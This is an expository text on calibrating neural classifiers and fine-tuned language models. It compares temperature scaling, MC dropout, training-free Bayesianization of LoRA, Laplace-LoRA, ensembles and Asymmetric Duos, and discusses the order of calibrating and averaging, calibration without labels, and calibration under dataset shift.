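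Some published results for Laplace methods can't be right. Chun and colleagues report that Laplace-LoRA had an accuracy of 0.887 on RACE and 0.861 on OpenBookQA, with areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.650 and 0.513. At those accuracies, a model that ranked every wrong answer above every right one would still have areas of about 0.72 and 0.68. The low scores must come from an error in the evaluation, so they aren't reliable evidence about the method.

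### Training-free Bayesianization of LoRA

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds Gaussian noise to a trained LoRA adapter, using the largest amount that leaves its performance nearly unchanged.

1. Factor the adapter's matrix B into a set of perpendicular directions with strengths d₁ to dᵣ. Rewrite the product BA as B′A′, which gives exactly the same outputs but has one row of A′ for each direction.
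2. Add independent noise to the entries of A′, with standard deviation ω/dᵢ in row i. Multiplying by B′ then produces noise of the same size ω in every direction. For strengths of 2 and 0.5 and ω = 0.01, the two rows get noise of 0.005 and 0.02.
3. Search for the largest ω at which the average NLL on a set of examples changes by no more than 0.3%. The researchers used 500 training examples and at most five rounds of search.
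4. At test time, average the probabilities from ten noisy passes.

The examples in the third step need no human labels, since the model's own predictions can replace those labels. The search also needs no gradients. On BoolQ, it took less than a quarter as long as fine-tuning, but on the smallest dataset it took up to 3.6 times as long.

However, the search never compares confidence with accuracy. It would also add as much noise as the limit allows to a well-calibrated adapter, and averaging would then make that adapter underconfident. The 0.3% limit worked across the researchers' datasets, but they recommend a larger one for an adapter that has overfitted its training data.

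On six tasks combined, the method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.047 to 0.011. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.5%, and negative log-likelihood (NLL) improved only from 0.35 to 0.34. Ten passes over the test set took 1,114 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for a deterministic pass.

Adding the noise only to the last layer was much faster, because the rest of the model ran just once. Ten samples took 182 seconds and gave an ECE of 0.011 again, and 100 samples took 924 seconds and gave 0.009. Noise in the earlier layers therefore contributed little to calibration on these tasks, so a single temperature could plausibly have done as well. However, the main comparison doesn't include temperature scaling.

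MC dropout helped less than training-free Bayesianization. With an adapter fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge, the ECE was 0.164 for the deterministic pass, 0.137 for MC dropout and 0.116 for training-free Bayesianization. The NLL was 1.20, 0.99 and 0.85, in the same order. On OpenBookQA, MC dropout left the ECE at 0.098, while training-free Bayesianization reduced it to 0.072.

The Laplace-LoRA results in the same comparison are again doubtful. On ARC-Easy, Shi and colleagues report an accuracy of 91%, an ECE of 0.053 and an NLL of 1.04. These figures can all be true only if, when the model was wrong, it typically gave the right answer a probability of around one in ten thousand. Laplace-LoRA softens predictions, so it shouldn't produce probabilities that low, and the plain model's NLL was only 0.46.

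### Disturbing the input instead of the network

Test-time augmentation runs the unchanged network on several altered copies of an input and averages the predictions. For a photograph, the copies might be mirrored, cropped or slightly rotated. The method works with any network, including one without dropout, and needs no labels or training data.

The alterations must not change the right answer. Mirroring a photo of a cat is fine, but mirroring a "b" makes it look like a "d", and deleting a random word from a review could turn "not good" into "good". For multiple-choice questions, one natural alteration is to reorder the options, because their order can influence a language model's answer.

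As with stochastic passes, the averaged prediction can have a higher NLL than the ordinary one. The spread measures how sensitive the network is to the chosen alterations, which may have little to do with its typical mistakes. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, plain confidence was better at finding mistakes on clean images.

### What each method needs and what it can change

Deep ensembles and mixing two models both require training, but they are useful for comparison. In the table, "confidence" means the overall level of confidence, and "ranking" means which inputs get the most confident predictions.

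| Method | Data needed | Other requirements | Computation per prediction | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled held-out data, from about 50 examples | None | About one pass | Confidence; ranking only with three or more classes |
| Isotonic regression | More labelled held-out data | None | About one pass | Confidence; ranking, mainly through ties; labels with three or more classes |
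| MC dropout | None, unless someone tunes the rate | Dropout layers, original or inserted | T passes | Confidence, ranking and accuracy |
| Test-time augmentation | None | Alterations that keep the right answer | One pass per copy | Confidence, ranking and accuracy |
| Last-layer Laplace | Training data | Access to the last layer's inputs | About one pass | Confidence and ranking |
| Laplace-LoRA | Training data | An adapter and its gradients | One pass plus gradients | Confidence, ranking and accuracy |
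| Training-free Bayesianization | About 500 examples, labels optional | A LoRA adapter | Ten passes, or about 1.5 with noise in the last layer only | Confidence, ranking and accuracy |
| Mixing in a small second model | Labelled held-out data | Fine-tuning the second model | About 1.2 passes | Confidence, ranking and accuracy |
| Deep ensemble | Training data | Training every member | One pass per member | Confidence, ranking and accuracy |

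Temperature scaling doesn't change which label the model predicts, so it can't reduce accuracy or correct a wrong label. Methods that can change the predicted label may raise or lower accuracy.

### A comparison on six question sets

In *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on one model, Qwen2-7B. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on six multiple-choice datasets (ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, RACE and SciQ) and repeated everything with five random seeds.

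Their own method, called an Asymmetric Duo, adds a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned separately on the same questions. It combines the two models' logits:

z = α · z_large + β · z_small

The researchers choose α and β to minimise NLL on labelled validation data. The two numbers don't have to add up to one, so α also acts as a temperature of 1/α on the large model. These are the average results on ARC-Challenge:

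- plain model: ECE 0.131, NLL 2.075
- ensemble of two fine-tuned models: ECE 0.101, NLL 1.682
- Laplace-LoRA: ECE 0.098, NLL 1.212
- temperature scaling: ECE 0.044, NLL 0.496
- small second model mixed in: ECE 0.039, NLL 0.469

Temperature scaling provided 98% of the Duo's improvement in NLL. The difference in ECE between the two is smaller than the variation between seeds, but the difference in NLL is more convincing. The Duo had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six question sets, as did three other pairs of models. The second model must therefore contribute some information that rescaling can't.

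The Duo takes about 1.22 times the computation of the large model alone and needs the fitted weights. When the researchers simply averaged the two models' logits on ARC-Challenge, the ECE was 0.116 and the NLL was 1.442, so combining predictions without correcting their scale left most of the overconfidence.

These models were unusually overconfident, which favours temperature scaling. The plain model was right on 87% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but its NLL was worse than 1.386, the result of giving each of four options a probability of 25%. Training was long, with 10,080 steps of four questions each, so the model would have gone through ARC-Challenge's 1,119 training questions about 36 times. Fitting gave α = 0.162, which divides the large model's logits by about 6.

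Akturk and colleagues did not include MC dropout among their main baselines, but their logits suggest that it would have had difficulty matching the Duo. On CommonsenseQA, the right answer's logit was typically 22 higher than that of the closest wrong answer, and the Duo reduced this gap to 3.8. According to the two-class formula, averaging would soften the prediction as much only if the noise in the gap had a standard deviation of about 9. The difference between the methods would probably be smaller after shorter fine-tuning.

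BLoB was the closest baseline to MC dropout. It learns during fine-tuning how much noise to use in each adapter weight, then averages ten passes. BLoB had a lower NLL than both temperature scaling and the Duo on five of the six sets, but used about eight times as much computation as the Duo. It did badly on ARC-Challenge, with an ECE of 0.123 and an NLL of 1.347.

Shi and colleagues' results help separate the effect of BLoB's training from that of its noise. On OpenBookQA, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.098 after ordinary fine-tuning. After BLoB training, it was 0.064 with a deterministic pass and 0.029 with an average of ten noisy passes. Averaging can therefore improve calibration a lot if the network has learned suitable noise, which a finished network with its default dropout rate has not.

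### Fitting the temperature after averaging

Averaging and temperature scaling can work together, because a temperature can correct whatever overconfidence or underconfidence remains in the mean prediction. With p̄ₖ for the average probability of class k, the combined prediction is

pₖ(τ) = p̄ₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ p̄ⱼ^(1/τ)

The order matters because both steps soften the prediction. For the earlier classifier, with a logit of 3 and an accuracy of 80%, the deterministic pass needs τ = 2.16 to lower its confidence from 0.95 to 0.80. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, averaging already lowers the confidence to 0.87, so the mean prediction needs only τ = 1.37. Applying the deterministic pass's temperature to the mean prediction would lower the confidence to 0.71, making the classifier clearly underconfident.

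Rahaman and Thiery found the same effect in deep ensembles trained on all of CIFAR-100.

- Single networks had an ECE of 0.098, and their average had 0.059.
- After each network got its own temperature, single networks had an ECE of 0.021, but their average had 0.132.
- With one temperature fitted after averaging, the ECE was 0.034.

Calibrating the networks before averaging, rather than calibrating the ensemble afterwards, more than doubled the ensemble's ECE, because the average of calibrated but differing predictions is underconfident. NLL was also lower when calibration followed averaging (0.770 compared with 0.859). The same applies to stochastic passes, but the effect should be smaller because they usually differ less from one another.

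The fitted temperature may be below 1. If the classifier in the example were right 98% of the time, its averaged prediction would need τ = 0.49 to restore the confidence that averaging removed. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature was consistently below 1. Requiring τ ≥ 1 is a sensible safeguard for a deterministic pass with few labels, but after averaging it can prevent the right correction.

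Fitting the temperature to the averaged output, rather than to each pass's own output, matters most. Rahaman and Thiery also tried applying one shared temperature to every network before averaging, with the temperature chosen by the score of the average. This worked about as well as applying it afterwards, and *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* confirms the result. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found only small differences in NLL between the two orders on CIFAR-100, usually in favour of applying the temperature first. Applying it afterwards is simpler because it doesn't change the label predicted by the average and requires storing only the averaged probabilities.

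The best order for calibrating and averaging may be different on shifted data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that calibrating an ensemble's members before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted images, while calibrating after averaging was better on images like the training data. This is likely because calibrating the members and averaging them both soften the predictions. The ensemble is then underconfident on familiar images, but its lower confidence is a better match when accuracy falls. However, *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that scaling before averaging did much worse than plain averaging on a dataset of crack paths.

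The mechanics study is an exception to the general advantage of temperature scaling. Ensemble averaging improved calibration more consistently than temperature scaling did, and applying temperature scaling to the ensemble gave mixed results. The ensemble consisted of separately trained networks, so the finding supports deep ensembles more directly than MC dropout.

For MC dropout, the temperature should be fitted to labelled predictions made with the same dropout rate and number of passes that the system will use. A second temperature is easy to fit to the deterministic pass, and the two corrected predictions can then be compared on labelled data that neither fit used. If averaging doesn't improve the NLL, the extra passes aren't worth running for calibration.

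### When there are no labels

Someone who downloads a trained classifier may have inputs but no labels for them, and temperature scaling needs labels. The original training data are a poor substitute because the network has already fitted them, so it makes too few mistakes on them to reveal its overconfidence on new examples. Rahaman and Thiery tried fitting the temperature on training images, including images altered with mixup and other augmentations, but did not get satisfactory results.

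MC dropout, test-time augmentation and training-free Bayesianization can all be used without labels, but nobody can then check whether softening the predictions helps. Softening is reasonable to try on a large language model after long fine-tuning, which is usually overconfident, but not on a network trained with mixup or label smoothing, which may already be underconfident.

Labelling a small sample is often better. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks with mixup on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, then used 50 more to fit a temperature to the networks' average prediction. The ECE fell from 0.139 to 0.033, although it varied by 0.019 between sets of 50. Akturk and colleagues refitted their two weights on a random fifth of the validation data, and the test NLL stayed within 0.011 of its original value on five of the six question sets. Results varied more on ARC-Challenge, where a fifth of the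 data was about 60 questions.

A few hours of labelling can therefore replace extra passes on every future input. Averaging without labels makes more sense when labels are very expensive, such as when each one requires a biopsy, or when the system must be used before the right answers can be known.

### When the data have changed

A fixed temperature can't correct for a later drop in a network's accuracy. Suppose temperature scaling has correctly lowered the confidence for a logit of 3 to 0.80. If the network still gives logits of 3 on new data but is right only 60% of the time, the scaled confidence stays at 0.80. Averaging can lower the confidence if the passes disagree more on the new data, but to bring it from 0.80 down to 0.60, the standard deviation of the logit would have to rise from about 3 to nearly 12.

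In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues carried out the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift, testing many existing classifiers. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), corrections fitted after training fell short in that comparison, while ensembles kept their calibration. The networks in a deep ensemble come from separate training runs, so this result may not extend to averaging in general, although people often cite it as support.

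Newer experiments confirm the first half of that finding. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), corrections fitted on clean images greatly improved the calibration of recent image networks on similar images and on mildly corrupted ones. The benefit shrank as corruption increased, and under severe corruption some corrected networks were worse calibrated than uncorrected ones. Isotonic regression and other flexible methods also lost much of their advantage over a single temperature.

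*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers on images with artificial clouds added. Under moderately heavy cloud, a temperature fitted on clear images left one model's ECE almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 without scaling. Deep ensembles helped somewhat but remained badly calibrated. Under the heaviest cloud, temperature scaling worsened ECE but improved NLL, probably because it made the most confident mistakes less confident.

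For language models, a change of task can have a similar effect. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four models on multiple-choice questions. When the temperature was fitted on a general set of instructions and answers, ECE improved for two models and worsened for the other two. The largest increase was from 0.178 to 0.251, for a version of Llama 3.1. The average over the four models was 0.170, almost the same as the 0.171 without correction. When the temperature was fitted on labelled questions from the right task, the average fell to 0.042.

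A temperature fitted on the original data can still work when the data change. Rahaman and Thiery tested their small-data ensemble on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. Plain averaging had an ECE of 0.151, worse than the single networks' 0.066, but a temperature fitted on the original data after averaging reduced it to 0.017. The ensemble, trained with mixup, was underconfident on clean images and evidently on noisy ones too, so the same correction worked for both.

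There is only weak evidence that MC dropout works better when the test data differs from the training data. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA and tested it on college chemistry questions. The ECE was 0.325 for the deterministic pass, 0.309 for MC dropout, 0.189 for an ensemble and 0.146 for training-free Bayesianization. The test set has only about 100 questions, but the ensemble's advantage over MC dropout is large. In the text experiments described earlier, MC dropout did slightly better than temperature scaling on changed data for Llama 3, but worse for BERT.

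*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025), a study of treatment effects, suggests that MC dropout might be preferable to an ensemble under milder shifts. It measured the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error. For an ensemble of five networks, the correlation was 0.83 under a strong shift but only about 0.04 under milder ones, apparently because the five networks had learned nearly the same function. MC dropout's correlation stayed between 0.21 and 0.45 in all conditions, because dropout adds noise whether or not separate networks would agree. The networks estimated numbers rather than classes, and the result concerns how well uncertainty ranks errors, not calibration.

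If unlabelled examples of the new data are available, importance weighting may keep the old labels useful. It gives more weight to the old examples that resemble the new data when fitting the temperature. Suppose kitchen appliances made up 10% of the old reviews and make up 50% of the new ones. Each old kitchen review then gets a weight of 5, and every other old review gets a weight of 0.56. With 500 old labels, the weighted fit is about as precise as a fit to 180 equally weighted labels.

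*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work. The relation between inputs and labels must not have changed, and the old data must cover the kinds of input in the new data. If none of the old reviews were in Finnish, no weighting can make up for that, so someone has to label a sample of Finnish reviews and refit the temperature.
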